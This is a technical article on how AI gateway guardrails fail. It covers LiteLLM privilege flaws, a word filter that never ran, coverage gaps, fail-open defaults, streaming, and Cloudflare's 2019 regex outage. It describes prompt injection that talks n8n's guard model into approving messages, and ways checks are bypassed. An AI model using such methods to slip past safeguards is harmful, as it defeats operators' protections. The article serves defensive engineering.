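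*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. That is almost 300 gateways, though some may not have been running a vulnerable version. The share among all gateways could be lower, because companies that leave a gateway open to the internet may also be less careful with keys. Even so, the share is far too high to rely on the key as a defense.

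A strong master key was not enough protection either, because of two privilege flaws that Obsidian reported in February 2026 and published on June 11. The first, CVE-2026-47101, involved keys that ordinary users could create for themselves, listing the functions each key could call. The list was supposed to narrow a key's permissions, but part of the gateway's code treated it as granting them, and the gateway never checked it against the user's role. The second, CVE-2026-47102, let users who could edit their own account records change the field that determined their role.

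Before version 1.82.0, the first of these flaws alone let an ordinary user submit a live Python check, because the functions for saving checks relied on an earlier part of the gateway to turn away non-administrators. From 1.82.0, those functions also verified that the user was an administrator, so an attacker had to become one first, which the second flaw made possible. Version 1.83.10 repaired the role field and the sandbox, but users could still give themselves extra permissions until the last fixes for key permissions came in 1.83.14 on April 25.

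Attackers could also get past the barrier in other ways. Until version 1.83.0, another management function lacked an administrator check and could let an ordinary user run code, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026). CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw in the code that verified keys, so text in a request could become part of a database command. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that this flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. LiteLLM also disclosed in March that if a custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, the gateway could copy the sender's key into logs that other staff could read.

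Keys also leak through carelessness. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces a malicious release of LiteLLM that October to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. LiteLLM's customers can leak a master key the same way its makers did.

A severity score can reasonably account for the need for an administrator key, as Red Hat's 7.2 does, but that requirement should not also lower the estimate of what an attacker could do with the key. LiteLLM's bug bounty has a similar bias, since it pays for supply-chain attacks and for access without a key. Researchers have less reason to report a flaw that requires administrator access, even though an attacker may be able to get that access through another flaw.

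Upgrading does not undo an earlier intrusion. Obsidian recommends that companies review every custom check stored on the gateway, confirm who has administrator rights, and replace the gateway's credentials if they suspect someone has seen them. It also recommends inspecting callbacks, pieces of code that the gateway loads from its configuration file and can run on every request. Callbacks don't appear in the administrator's web pages, so someone who reviews only the checks listed there could miss an intruder's code.

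## LiteLLM and n8n: active checks that did not protect

LiteLLM's paying customers can give the gateway a list of forbidden words, and a check should refuse any request that contains one. In some versions, the check never applied the list to ordinary chat messages. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797* describes administrators who believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active when no input validation runs. Red Hat notes that the flaw doesn't let anyone run code or steal data, so the harm comes from relying on a filter that doesn't work.

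### A label that never matched

In *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*, Eric-c (2026), the researcher who reported the flaw, attributes it to a one-letter difference between two labels. Before LiteLLM forwards a request, it passes the request to each check with a label for the type of call. The word filter ran only if the label was "completion", the usual term for text that a model generates. But LiteLLM labeled ordinary chat requests "acompletion", in which the "a" stands for asynchronous, meaning that the gateway can handle other requests while it waits. The filter's code skipped requests with any other label, so it exited without reading the message or raising an error. A second check, which sends text to Microsoft's Azure Content Safety service, made the same comparison.

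The filter's programmer had good reason to expect "completion", because LiteLLM lists that label in its instructions for writing custom checks. The filter would have been safer if it had skipped only the call types known to contain no text and scanned everything else. An unfamiliar label would then have caused an unnecessary scan instead of a missed one.

The official record is less clear about what went wrong. VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), published on June 21 by the vulnerability database that assigned the CVE number, places the flaw in the "Completions Interface" and attributes it to manipulation of the "prompt" argument. Many AI services have an older completions route, which takes text in a field called "prompt", and a chat route, which takes a list of messages. Eric-c's report names the chat route, but someone reading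 the VulDB record could conclude that only the older route was affected. Getting past the filter also required no manipulation. A customer who typed a forbidden word in an ordinary message would have done so without knowing the filter was there.

VulDB rates the severity at 6.3 and Red Hat, provisionally, at 4.3. Both assume that the sender needs a valid key. VulDB counts a small loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, while Red Hat counts only integrity. Red Hat is right to leave out availability, since a filter that doesn't run can't make the service unusable. Whether confidentiality is lost depends on what the list bans. If a company bans the name of an unreleased product to stop staff from sending it to an outside provider, the name can leak when the filter doesn't run.

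It is unclear when LiteLLM repaired the flaw, or whether it did. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51211 · Berriai · Litellm* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, recommends version 1.82.6 or later. VulDB's record lists 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected but names no fixed version, and Red Hat's *Bug 2491142 (CVE-2026-12797)* (2026) still listed none on June 23. LiteLLM has discussed several other flaws on its blog since March, but the posts from that period in its *17 posts tagged with "security"* don't mention this one. Positive Technologies may have chosen 1.82.6 only because it follows the last version listed as affected. Eric-c submitted the report on April 23, a day after the stable release of 1.83.10, so 1.82.5 was already out of date and may only be the last version Eric-c examined.

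Positive Technologies also suggests restricting access to the faulty function as a temporary measure. That wouldn't help, because the function is the filter itself and the gateway calls it. Administrators have to test the filter to know whether it works.

### The same text in different fields

A check can run and still miss text if it was written for a different request format. API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, gives the example of *reasoning*, the text some models write before they answer. An application may send this text back to the model with the customer's next question. The chat route carries it in a field of the assistant's message, the route that follows Anthropic's format carries it in a "thinking" block, and OpenAI's newer Responses route carries it in the content and summary of a separate item. AISIX scans all three, but it needs a separate extraction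 rule for each. A gateway with only the first rule would block a sentence on the chat route but let the same sentence through on the other two.

Formats also change after someone has written the check. On two routes, AISIX passes correctly formatted parts of a streamed answer to the customer unscanned if it doesn't recognize their type, because rejecting them would cut off legitimate answers.

LiteLLM made a stricter choice for a different check. *In-memory Prompt Injection Detection* describes this check, which looks for text that tries to override a model's instructions. It covers six routes and scans text attachments and the results of tool calls as well. It can't read audio, video or PDF files, so by default it refuses any request that contains one. This keeps those files from getting through unscanned, but it would also stop a customer of the garden shop from attaching a PDF receipt.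 An administrator can turn the refusal off, which lets the receipt through unscanned.

### Gaps that vendors document

Some coverage gaps are deliberate. AISIX applies no checks to its Files routes, which applications use to upload and download files. If the garden shop bans a word, AISIX will block it in a chat message but let it through in an uploaded file. The usage records don't show this, because the fields for guardrail results are empty. API7 tells operators to screen files before they reach the gateway.

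Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail* describes a check for websites built with Drupal, an open-source publishing system. By default, the check sends only the customer's latest message to a moderation service, but an administrator can have it scan all of them. It never inspects the model's answers. If no moderation service is configured, it blocks the request.

If a check scans the whole resent conversation at every turn, one forbidden word can block every later question, however innocent. Checking only new messages avoids this. API7 gives this reason for offering a latest-turn-only setting in AISIX, which scans everything by default. The setting relies on a check having approved the older messages when they were new, which may not have happened if the conversation began before the operator turned the check on.

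It may also be false if the application stores each message before checking it, which OpenAI's Guardrails instructions warn against. Drupal's default would miss a blocked message resent this way, because that message is no longer the latest one. AISIX's setting covers everything since the model's last reply, so it would still catch the message if the model had not replied in between.

Microsoft excludes audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, from its content filter. If the garden shop uses Whisper to let customers dictate text, the filter inspects that text only if the shop then sends it to a chat model that the filter covers. The shop could therefore publish a dictated product review that Microsoft's filter never inspected.

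The LiteLLM flaw was a defect, because the filter didn't work as LiteLLM had told customers it would, and only a code change could fix it. The gaps in AISIX, Drupal and Microsoft's filter are disclosed limits. The software behaves as documented, and the operator has to add another check or close the route. The unchecked text is just as harmful either way, but the distinction determines who has to act and whether anyone is likely to issue a CVE number.

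Disclosing the gap helps only operators who read the page that describes it. AISIX already marks a usage record when a check fails and the gateway lets the request through, so it could presumably mark file transfers as unscreened too. Operators would then find the gap in the records without knowing about it beforehand.

AISIX also lets an operator enable a check without attaching it to any model, user or team, in which case it inspects nothing. The paid version's dashboard shows such a check as "Not attached", and the gateway logs a single warning. Deleting a model can leave an enabled check unattached, because it also deletes the check's attachment to that model.

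### Testing with a canary request

A *canary request* is a harmless request that a working check must refuse. LiteLLM's *Enterprise Features*, from an older copy of its documentation, describes one for the filter that later failed. The administrator bans the word "hello" and then sends "Hello world!". If Eric-c's account is right, an affected version would have let the message reach the model. The capital H also tests whether the filter ignores case.

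A real shop can't ban "hello", so it needs a word that no customer would use. Suppose the garden shop bans an invented plant name, "flumbleroot". Customers can reach the assistant through the website's chat, a phone app or a contact form, and each of these lets them type a question and add a caption to a photo. The shop sends the word through all six combinations:

| Route | Canary in the question | Canary in the photo caption |
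|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Refused | Answered |
| Phone app | Answered | Answered |
| Contact form | Refused | Refused |

A programmer who tested the check only with questions on the website would have concluded that it worked. On the website, the extraction code is probably skipping captions. In the phone app, the check doesn't seem to run at all. A mismatched label like LiteLLM's could cause this, and so could a setting. For example, AISIX lets an operator combine several models into a group. If the operator attaches a check to one model and the app sends its requests to the group, the check doesn't run, even when the group passes the request to that model.

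A refusal can also be misleading. A check that blocks everything would pass this test, so the shop should send the same six requests without the invented word and confirm that the assistant answers them. It should also look in the logs to see which check refused the canary, since a different check may have blocked it.

Checks on the model's answers need a separate canary, because if the input check refuses a request, the model never writes an answer for the output check to inspect. The shop could ban a second invented word only in answers, then ask the assistant to repeat that word.

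An operator can test a word filter with an invented word such as "flumbleroot", but a classifier trained to recognize violence is unlikely to react to one. Testing a classifier requires a sample that the vendor expects it to catch. LiteLLM provides one for its prompt injection check, which should refuse the sample on all six routes, and also when it appears in a tool's result or a text attachment.

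The shop should repeat the test after every update, because coverage can change without anyone editing a check. AISIX used to scan the reasoning in a model's answers on some routes, but it no longer does so on any route. A rule that once blocked an answer because of a word in the reasoning now lets that answer through. Coverage can also shrink when an operator adds a model. If a check uses a wildcard to cover all of one provider's models, and the operator later adds one of them under its exact name, the check stops applying to that model.

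### A guard model that users could talk round

A canary would probably not have revealed a flaw in n8n, because n8n's check was running and could still have blocked an ordinary test message. n8n is an automation platform where people build workflows by connecting steps called nodes. The garden shop could connect a node that receives customers' emails to one that drafts replies. A Guardrail node between them can use a language model to check whether each email is acceptable.

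OSV's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026) reproduces n8n's advisory of February 26. A person using a workflow could write a message that bypassed the guardrail node's default instructions. Corgea's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* identifies this flaw as CVE-2026-56349. n8n's advisory lists every version before 2.10.0 as affected and 2.10.0 as fixed. It advises anyone who can't upgrade to limit access to trusted users and consider what a bypass would mean for their workflow, but warns that these measures don't fully remove the risk. Depending on the workflow, a wrongly approved email might lead to a strange draft that an employee deletes, or to an automatic refund.

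The advisory rates the severity at 3.7 on the older CVSS scale and 6.3 on the newer one, assuming only a small effect on integrity in both cases. For LiteLLM's unfiltered path to live checks, the newer scale gave the lower score.

n8n's advisory doesn't explain the cause. CVE Reports' *n8n Guardrail Bypass* (2026), an outside analysis, blames two weaknesses. The node didn't separate its own instructions from the user's text well enough, and it was too lenient about the form of the model's verdict. The analysis also gives the title of the code change that fixed the flaw, which mentions both prompt injection and stricter validation, so this explanation is probably correct.

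A guard model of this kind gets its rules and the customer's text in the same prompt, so the prompt usually has markers, called *delimiters*, around the customer's text. If the delimiters are weak, the model may mistake part of that text for a new rule and approve a message it should have refused.

### Why databases can separate commands from data

Database programmers have a similar problem. Suppose the garden shop's software looks up orders by inserting the customer's surname between quotation marks in a database command. The surname O'Brien causes an error because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. A hostile customer could enter a "surname" in which a valid command follows the apostrophe. This type of flaw, which LiteLLM had in its key verification, is called *SQL injection*, after the language that most databases use.

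A reliable repair exists. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot where the surname belongs, and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command without looking at the surname, so nothing in the surname can change that structure. O'Brien's apostrophe is then just a character to search for. The programmer doesn't have to predict what a hostile customer might type. (Slots work for values such as names and dates but generally not for the names of tables, which need an allowlist.)

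Language models have no equivalent slot for untrusted text. An application can label one message as the operator's and another as the customer's, but the model receives the labels and the text as one sequence. Training makes the model more likely to obey the operator and treat the customer's text as material to judge, but unusual wording can overcome this learned tendency. A database, by contrast, applies the same fixed grammar however a value is worded.

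CVE Reports recommends using delimiters that users are unlikely to type, or removing delimiters from their text. This is worth doing because it stops a customer from faking the end of their own message, but it doesn't stop the model from obeying an instruction between the real delimiters. CVE Reports also suggests telling the model to ignore any user text that contradicts the rules. That may make the model more resistant, but this instruction is part of the same prompt, and the customer's text can contradict it too.

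Version 2.10.0 can therefore fix the weaknesses that n8n's developers found, but it can't guarantee that no message will mislead the guard model. A conventional classifier that only returns scores avoids part of the problem, because it has no written instructions for a customer to override. But it can still misjudge a message, and it can't apply a new rule that an operator writes in plain English.

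### Validating the verdict

The other half of the n8n repair concerned the model's reply, which conventional code can validate much more reliably. Programs often require a reply to follow a *schema*, a description of the fields it must contain and the kind of value allowed in each. Suppose the garden shop's guard model must return one field, "acceptable", with the value true or false. A lenient program might treat a missing field as approval. If the field appeared twice with different values, the program might use the last one. A strict program would reject both replies. CVE Reports recommends strict validation for all structured replies from language models.

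An administrator can add a guard model to LiteLLM's prompt injection check and choose a word that signals danger, which is "UNSAFE" in the documentation's example. The gateway then looks for that word in the guard model's reply. If the model answered "This looks like an attack" instead, its verdict would be right, but the gateway would apparently let the request through. An allowlist would be safer, with the gateway forwarding a request only if the reply is exactly "SAFE". The match has to be exact because a search for "SAFE" would also find it inside "UNSAFE".

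Strict validation catches malformed verdicts, but if a customer's message causes the guard model to wrongly return "acceptable: true" in the correct format, the reply still passes. An operator therefore shouldn't let a guard model's approval be the only condition for something costly, such as a refund. The garden shop could also set a maximum refund amount in ordinary code, where the text of an email can't change it.

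A strict program will sometimes reject a reply from a properly working guard model because the model added a polite sentence before its verdict. The program then has no verdict, as if the check had timed out, so someone must decide in advance whether the customer's message goes through in such cases.

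## Microsoft, Cloudflare and OpenAI: when a check is late or fails

When a check gives no verdict, the software has to either forward the customer's request or refuse it. Many operators leave this setting at the vendor's default.

### What vendors' software does by default

According to an April 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation, the company's content filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The response has HTTP status 200, the standard code for success. The only sign of the failure is an error object where the filter's results would normally be, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

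The garden shop's application therefore has to look for this object, as well as check whether the filter refused the prompt or cut off the answer. Answers that pass every filter can also arrive without moderation details, so the application has to assume that the filter ran unless it finds an error. A safer design would mark every inspected answer as checked, so that the application could detect when a check hadn't happened.

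Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a copy from October 2024, already told developers to check for the error object. But it left the final "s" off the field's name, while its sample answers included it. A program that used the name as given would have looked for a field that those answers don't contain, and would never have found an error. The 2026 version has the correct name.

Cloudflare, which runs a large network that sits in front of other companies' websites, also offers a gateway for AI models. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, updated on August 27, 2026, describes 14 categories of harm, each of which an operator can set to block, flag or ignore. If any category is set to block and the gateway gets no response from the guard model, it refuses the request. If the operator only flags categories, the gateway lets the request through without evaluation. For example, a shop that blocks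 violent crime and only flags elections would refuse a question about flowerpots during an outage, because the guard model hasn't checked the question for violent crime.

This rule follows the operator's intention fairly well, since someone who only wanted a record of violations would not expect the service to stop because the recording failed. Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, works differently. Its plugin for an outside scanner has an alert mode, which logs violations but lets the requests through. By default, though, the plugin refuses requests even in alert mode if it can't reach the scanner. A scanner outage could therefore take down the whole service of an operator who chose alert mode to try out a filter without risk.

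When a check in OpenAI's Guardrails library fails to execute, by default it returns the same result as for clean text, indicating that no violation triggered it. OpenAI has moved the library's documentation to a new site, which still describes this default. The example of a failure given there is an invalid model name. This is worse than a brief outage because the check would fail on every request, and each result would look clean, until someone noticed the mistake.

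The library does keep the information needed to tell the two apart. In the Python version, each result has a second field that records whether execution failed, along with the original error. A developer can also turn on a strict setting that raises an error whenever a check fails to run, which the application then has to handle. OpenAI's sample program handles only the error for a violation, so under the strict setting a broken check would stop the program. If the developer fixes this by logging any error and carrying on, the application fails open again.

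API7's AISIX gateway refuses the request by default, but before version 0.11.0 it let the request through if an operator's configuration file left the setting out. API7 also describes a change that can let more requests through. Keyword and personal-data checks used to ignore the fail-open setting because they don't call an outside service that could fail, but the setting now applies to them when the gateway can't read a request. If an operator turned the setting on for these checks when it had no effect, they will let unreadable requests through after the upgrade.

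API7's AISIX gateway can use OpenAI's moderation service as a check. According to API7's *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the gateway blocks the request if that service fails or times out. An OpenAI outage would therefore block requests at a company that uses API7's defaults, while a company that calls OpenAI's models through the Guardrails library would continue processing requests despite the failed check. Whether a check fails open depends on the code that calls it, so an operator can't infer it from the classifier's name.

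| Software | Request whose check gives no verdict | How to get the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's filter | Goes through | Have the application discard any answer with an error object |
| Cloudflare, any category on "block" | Refused | Flag categories instead of blocking them |
| Cloudflare, categories only flagged | Goes through | Set a category to "block" |
| OpenAI's library | Goes through | Turn on the strict setting and handle the error |
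| API7's AISIX | Refused | Turn on the fail-open setting |

The approach in the first row does not fully replace failing closed, because the model has already processed the prompt by the time the application receives the error object. The application can then only withhold the answer.

### Confusing names

OpenAI calls its default "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure". Locksmiths use the terms the same way. A fail-safe lock opens in a power cut so that nobody is trapped, and a fail-secure lock stays shut. But a railway signal that fails safe turns red, and Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper MITRE cites, used "fail-safe defaults" to mean refusing access unless a rule grants it. A security engineer who reads "fail-safe" in OpenAI's documentation could easily expect the strict behavior.

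The words "open" and "closed" don't have reliable meanings either. In Nokia's *Bypass modes*, which is about network equipment, failing "to closed" means traffic continues without inspection, and failing "to open" means the equipment drops the traffic. This matches the terms for electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed.

A single product can use "fail open" and "fail closed" for several settings. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes three in its DefenseClaw software. The first applies when the gateway returns an error or an unreadable reply, the second applies when the software can't reach the gateway at all, and the third overrides the first for a single command-line session. An operator who changes only the first to "closed" still has a system that fails open when the gateway is down. Checking what happens to the request in each case is safer than relying on the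 settings' names.

### Checks that run alongside the model

Even a check that works delays the request. Cloudflare estimates that its guard model typically adds about half a second to each request, and more for long texts. When several checks run one after another, their delays add up. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, a July 2026 essay on tianpan.co about operating guard models, recommends running independent checks at the same time, so that the customer waits only for the slowest. Three checks that take 100, 200 and 500 milliseconds then add 500 milliseconds instead of 800.

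Developers can save more time by running checks alongside the model. Suppose the garden shop's model takes three seconds to answer and an input check takes half a second. The customer waits three and a half seconds if the check runs first, but only three if both start together. The application can still discard the answer if the check finds a violation.

The customer never sees the discarded answer, but the shop has paid for it. The customer's text has also already reached the model's provider, so a check meant to keep card numbers inside the company would come too late. For such cases, OpenAI's library has a separate "preflight" stage that finishes before the call to the model, and OpenAI suggests masking personal details there.

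A late check can do more harm when the model can take actions. If the model can issue a refund, the money may be gone before a parallel check finishes. TrueFoundry, another gateway maker, completes its pre-tool checks before running the tool, and says the tool never executes if any of them fails. A developer can run a check while the model writes an answer, but a check on an action should finish before the action starts.

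### Streamed answers

With streaming, part of an answer can reach the customer before the rest has been checked. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes two modes. In the default mode, the service collects and filters each stretch of text before releasing it. In the asynchronous mode, it sends every word immediately and filters in the background. If the filter then finds a violation, it stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees that the filter will signal the violation within about 1,000 characters (roughly 170 English words) of the offending text.

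In one of Microsoft's samples, someone asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the words go out one at a time until the filter detects protected material and ends the answer. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing assistants in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal tools and creative writing. In 2024 only customers with special approval could choose the asynchronous mode. Now any customer can, but Microsoft warns that its promise to cover copyright claims may not extend to text that the filter flags afterwards.

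AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* also describes a synchronous default, which holds text back until it has been scanned, and an asynchronous alternative. OpenAI's library keeps streaming off by default. When streaming is on, the library checks the output while sending it to the user, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating content may briefly appear.

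Cloudflare's gateway doesn't yet support guardrails on streamed answers. It checks the prompt and can refuse it, but how it handles the answer depends on which of two interfaces the application calls, each with its own web address. With the first, Cloudflare evaluates the answer and logs the result, but the customer receives the full answer regardless. With the second, the gateway holds back the whole answer, checks it and delivers it in one piece. A developer who moves an application from the second interface to the first would get faster answers but lose enforcement on them, without changing any guardrail setting.

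Microsoft advises applications in asynchronous mode to remove flagged text from the screen. Removal keeps the text out of the saved conversation, and it helps if the customer had looked away or if other people open the page later. The tianpan.co essay is therefore too harsh in calling the removal of text that someone has already read "theater". But removal does nothing if one glance is enough to cause harm, as with someone's home address, or if another program has already acted on the answer.

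A gateway can hold back only a limited amount of text. API7's default limit for checks with this setting is 262,144 bytes, far more than most answers need, and AISIX rejects anything longer. Checking text in smaller pieces gets it to the customer sooner, but a forbidden statement may begin in one piece and end in the next. The essay recommends giving the check some of the previous piece along with each new one.

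### What 99.9% amounts to

Suppose a service handles one million requests a day, and its check fails to answer 0.1% of them, or 1,000 requests, in time. The service lets those requests through unchecked if the check fails open and refuses them if it fails closed.

Most of those requests are harmless. If one in 1,000 breaks the rules, failing closed turns away 999 legitimate requests for each bad one it stops. A check that fails less often turns away fewer of both, but the ratio stays the same, so an operator has to judge whether one missed violation is worse than 999 refusals. It is worse if the violation is an instruction to wipe a customer database, but not if it is a swear word. The ratio holds only if bad requests are no more common during failures than at other times, which stops being true if an attacker can overload the check on purpose.

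Each added fail-closed check brings more refusals. With five independent checks of the same reliability, a request gets through only if all five answer:

0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.99501

The service therefore refuses about 0.499% of its requests, or 4,990 a day. This is ten fewer than five times 1,000 because two checks fail on about ten requests a day, and the service refuses each of those requests only once.

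If the same five checks fail open, 4,990 requests a day miss at least one check, but nearly all of them still pass through the other four. A request would miss all five about once in a billion days. The remaining checks compensate for a missed one only where they overlap with it. A phone number filter, for example, can't detect the violent content that a missing violence classifier would have screened for.

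In practice, checks often share a server, a network connection or a provider. If all five always fail together, the fail-closed service refuses only 1,000 requests a day instead of 4,990. The fail-open service does much worse, because 1,000 requests a day now pass with no check. Placing checks on separate machines therefore helps operators most when they fail open, and it makes services that fail closed refuse more requests.

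Checks on long texts can fail more often than checks on short ones, because Cloudflare splits long texts into pieces and sends each piece to the guard model in a separate request. If each piece has a 99.9% chance of getting an answer and the gateway needs all of the answers, the check would fail about 1% of the time for a document in ten pieces, compared with 0.1% for a text sent in one piece.

### Why the average misleads

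A check has 99.9% availability if it fails on one request in every 1,000, spread evenly through the day, or if it fails only during one 43-minute outage in 30 days. The scattered failures are annoyances, but the outage shuts down a fail-closed service or leaves a fail-open one unguarded until the check recovers.

tianpan.co describes an outage of about this length. The model was healthy all night, but every request failed for forty minutes because the safety classifier timed out and the code around it turned each timeout into a refusal. The essay presents this as a common pattern and names no company, so it is an illustration, not a documented incident. Its explanation is plausible, though. Companies often give guard models only a fraction of the capacity they give the main model, so the checks run out first when traffic rises.

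A small overload can cause a nearly complete failure. Imagine a check that can process 100 texts a second, with a time limit of two seconds. At 90 texts a second, it keeps up. At 110, ten more texts join the queue every second. After 20 seconds there are 200 texts waiting, and a new one has to wait two seconds before the check even starts on it. From then on every verdict arrives too late, although the check is still processing 100 texts a second. Traffic exceeded capacity by a tenth, and the share of useful verdicts fell to zero. (The damage is much smaller if the server drops texts whose senders have stopped waiting, because it then spends its time on requests that can still use an answer.)

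Failures of this kind happen during the busiest periods. Suppose a tenth of the million daily requests arrive in one hour, or about 1,667 a minute. If all of the day's 1,000 failures happened in one of those minutes, they would affect 60% of the people using the service at that moment, but reported availability for the day would still be 99.9%.

### Choosing by type of harm

Failing closed is most justified when the harm cannot be undone, as with refunds, deleted files, server commands, and personal data that a company must not send to an outside provider. A customer can wait half an hour for a refund, but the shop may never recover one it should not have paid. Failing closed also suits children's services and legally required filters, where an operator could hardly justify switching off protection because a server was busy.

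Failing open makes sense when a missed violation is mild and people depend on the service. If the garden shop's off-topic filter is down, the worst likely result is that the assistant writes a customer a poem, which does less harm than refusing every customer. The tianpan.co essay gives another example, a coding assistant whose output filter mostly catches passwords and keys accidentally included in code, and describes ten unfiltered minutes as acceptable. That is reasonable if only a developer who already knows the password sees the code, but not if the assistant publishes its code automatically, because that makes the password public.

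Refusing to answer is sometimes dangerous. If a self-harm classifier times out when someone in crisis writes to a counselling service, an error message could harm them, and so could an unchecked answer from a model. A fixed message with a telephone number, written in advance by a human, is better than either.

Input and output checks can have different policies for when a check is late or fails. AISIX, for example, has separate input and output settings for checks that call outside services. For an assistant that only writes text, letting a question through unchecked is less risky if a working output check still inspects the answer. If the assistant can also take actions, it may have already acted by the time the output check runs.

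A single policy for the whole service therefore suits most companies poorly. tianpan.co recommends choosing a policy for each route by weighing the harm of a missed violation against that of a needless outage, and writing down the reasons. Otherwise, according to the essay, the choice tends to depend on whatever error-handling code somebody happened to write.

### Between forwarding and refusing

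If failures are independent, retrying each failed check once cuts the 1,000 daily failures to about one, because the chance of two failures in a row is one in a million. But when the check is overloaded, the retry will probably fail too, and it adds to the queue. In the earlier example, retrying every late request once could raise the load from 110 texts a second to 220.

DNSFilter's *Domain Categorization & System Load* describes an incident at the company, which filters websites by category. Some sites, including msn.com, lost their category labels, and the automation that tried to restore them sent too many repeated requests at once. This overloaded internal systems and left some sites without labels for longer. A gateway should retry only once, after a short random delay, and stop retrying when most attempts are failing. Retries should also be limited by how long customers are willing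 to wait, since a second attempt can double the delay.

A simpler backup check is often a better choice. It might be a pattern filter, a small classifier on the application's own server, or a stored verdict for a text that the main check has seen before. Cisco's DefenseClaw uses a simpler check during streaming, when time is short. It holds back the start of the answer, then scans again each time the text grows by at least 500 characters. These scans use only pattern rules and don't call the language model judge. A backup should run on different machines from the main check, or the same outage may stop both. It will miss some things that the main check would have caught.

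For that reason, it helps to limit what the assistant can do while a backup check is running. The garden shop's assistant could still answer questions about opening hours and look up orders, but not issue refunds or send emails. Ordinary code has to enforce this limit by withholding the refund and email tools.

Delayed delivery works when nobody needs an immediate response. The shop can hold a product review or a drafted email until the check recovers, so it neither publishes unchecked text nor loses the customer's work. It then has to release the backlog slowly, because sending thousands of held reviews at once may overload the check.

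### Noticing that a check has failed

An operator can't detect these problems from the usual availability metric. Microsoft calculates availability for its Azure OpenAI service by counting responses with a status code of 500 or higher as server errors, but an answer that skipped the filter has status 200. If the filter were down for an hour and every request went through, measured availability for that hour would be 100%.

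The same set of measurements includes "Total Volume Sent For Safety Check", which an operator can compare with the total number of requests. A sudden gap suggests that the filter isn't running. The comparison is rough, because the filter doesn't cover audio models. It is also unclear whether a request counts when the service sends it to the filter or only when the filter finishes. If it counts when sent, a timeout would leave no gap. The garden shop would do better to count the error objects in its own application.

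A useful log records, for each request and each check, whether the check ran, its verdict, how long it took, and what the gateway did if there was no verdict. It also needs a separate value for failures. By default, the main field in OpenAI's library is set to "no violation" for both a clean text and a failed check, so anyone reading a log that keeps only that field can't tell the two apart.

Fail-closed systems block messages when a check fails, so an outage can look like a wave of forbidden messages. API7 labels both cases "blocked" in its measurements and adds a second label for the cause, such as a timeout. An operator who charts only the first label might mistake an outage for an attack.

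AISIX also records a reason when it lets a request through unchecked, but only the first reason if several checks fail. It doesn't record a bypass when an operator has chosen to release answers that are too long for the buffer, since API7 treats that as a deliberate trade-off. An empty field therefore doesn't prove that everything was checked. A request can also count as both bypassed and blocked, for example if the input check failed and the output check later blocked the answer. In that case the model's provider still received an unchecked prompt, which matters to a company that promised to keep certain data in-house.

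Alarms should be based on the share of checks that failed in the last few minutes, because a daily total hides short outages. They should also go off when requests keep arriving but no checks are completed. An error count would miss that case if the gateway never sent the requests to the check, as happened with LiteLLM's word filter.

If a service fails open, its log should also identify the requests that went through unchecked, so that the operator can check them once the service recovers. The operator has to keep the texts until then, which some privacy rules limit. The late check shows whether the outage let anything serious through. It can't take back an answer, but the shop may still have time to cancel a refund.

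## Cloudflare's 2019 outage: a filter pattern that exhausted a network

An overloaded check can take down the service it protects if both run on the same processors. This happened to Cloudflare on July 2, 2019, when a new filter rule made its customers' websites unreachable for 27 minutes. Graham-Cumming (2019), who had written the filter's software years earlier, gives an unusually full account in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

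The filter was Cloudflare's web application firewall, which inspects requests to customers' websites and blocks those that look like attacks. Like an AI guard layer, it stands between the public and a service and relies heavily on patterns.

### From deployment to recovery

At 13:42 UTC, an automatic process deployed a small change to the rules that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that makes a website deliver an attacker's code to its visitors. The change had been approved and had passed its automated tests. It contained a *regular expression*, a compact notation for text patterns such as "any run of digits". Matching text against this one used up nearly all the processing capacity Cloudflare had for web traffic in every city.

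The first alarm came three minutes later. Visitors saw error pages, and a colleague told Graham-Cumming that the network had lost 80% of its traffic. Ordinary traffic had triggered the pattern, though some staff suspected a new kind of attack.

By 14:00 the engineers had identified the firewall as the cause, and at 14:02 someone proposed switching it off worldwide. They could not do so until 14:07 because the outage had also locked them out of their own tools. They normally logged in through a Cloudflare product, which was down, so they had to use a bypass that they had rarely practiced. Traffic was back to normal by 14:09.

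Engineers kept the firewall off until 14:52 while they tested their explanation and their fix in a single city. In effect, they made it fail open manually, which left customers without the firewall for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working.

Cloudflare meant to run the new rule in "simulate" mode, in which a rule examines real traffic but blocks nothing, so that engineers can count its mistakes. This protects customers from false alarms, but the firewall still has to run the pattern, which can overload the processors.

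Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes and warns that naming only one may obscure what happened. A few weeks before the outage, engineers reworking the firewall to use less processor time had mistakenly removed a safeguard against patterns that use too much of it. The automated tests confirmed that the rules blocked attacks and let legitimate requests through, but they didn't measure processor use. Undoing a change required building the whole firewall twice, which took too long.

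### How backtracking multiplies the work

Many regular-expression engines work by *backtracking*. They try one way of matching the text, and if it fails, they return to the last choice point and try another. Graham-Cumming uses a simplified version of the faulty pattern, `.*.*=.*`, to explain the problem. The dot stands for any character, and the star means any number of them, including none, so the pattern means "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything".

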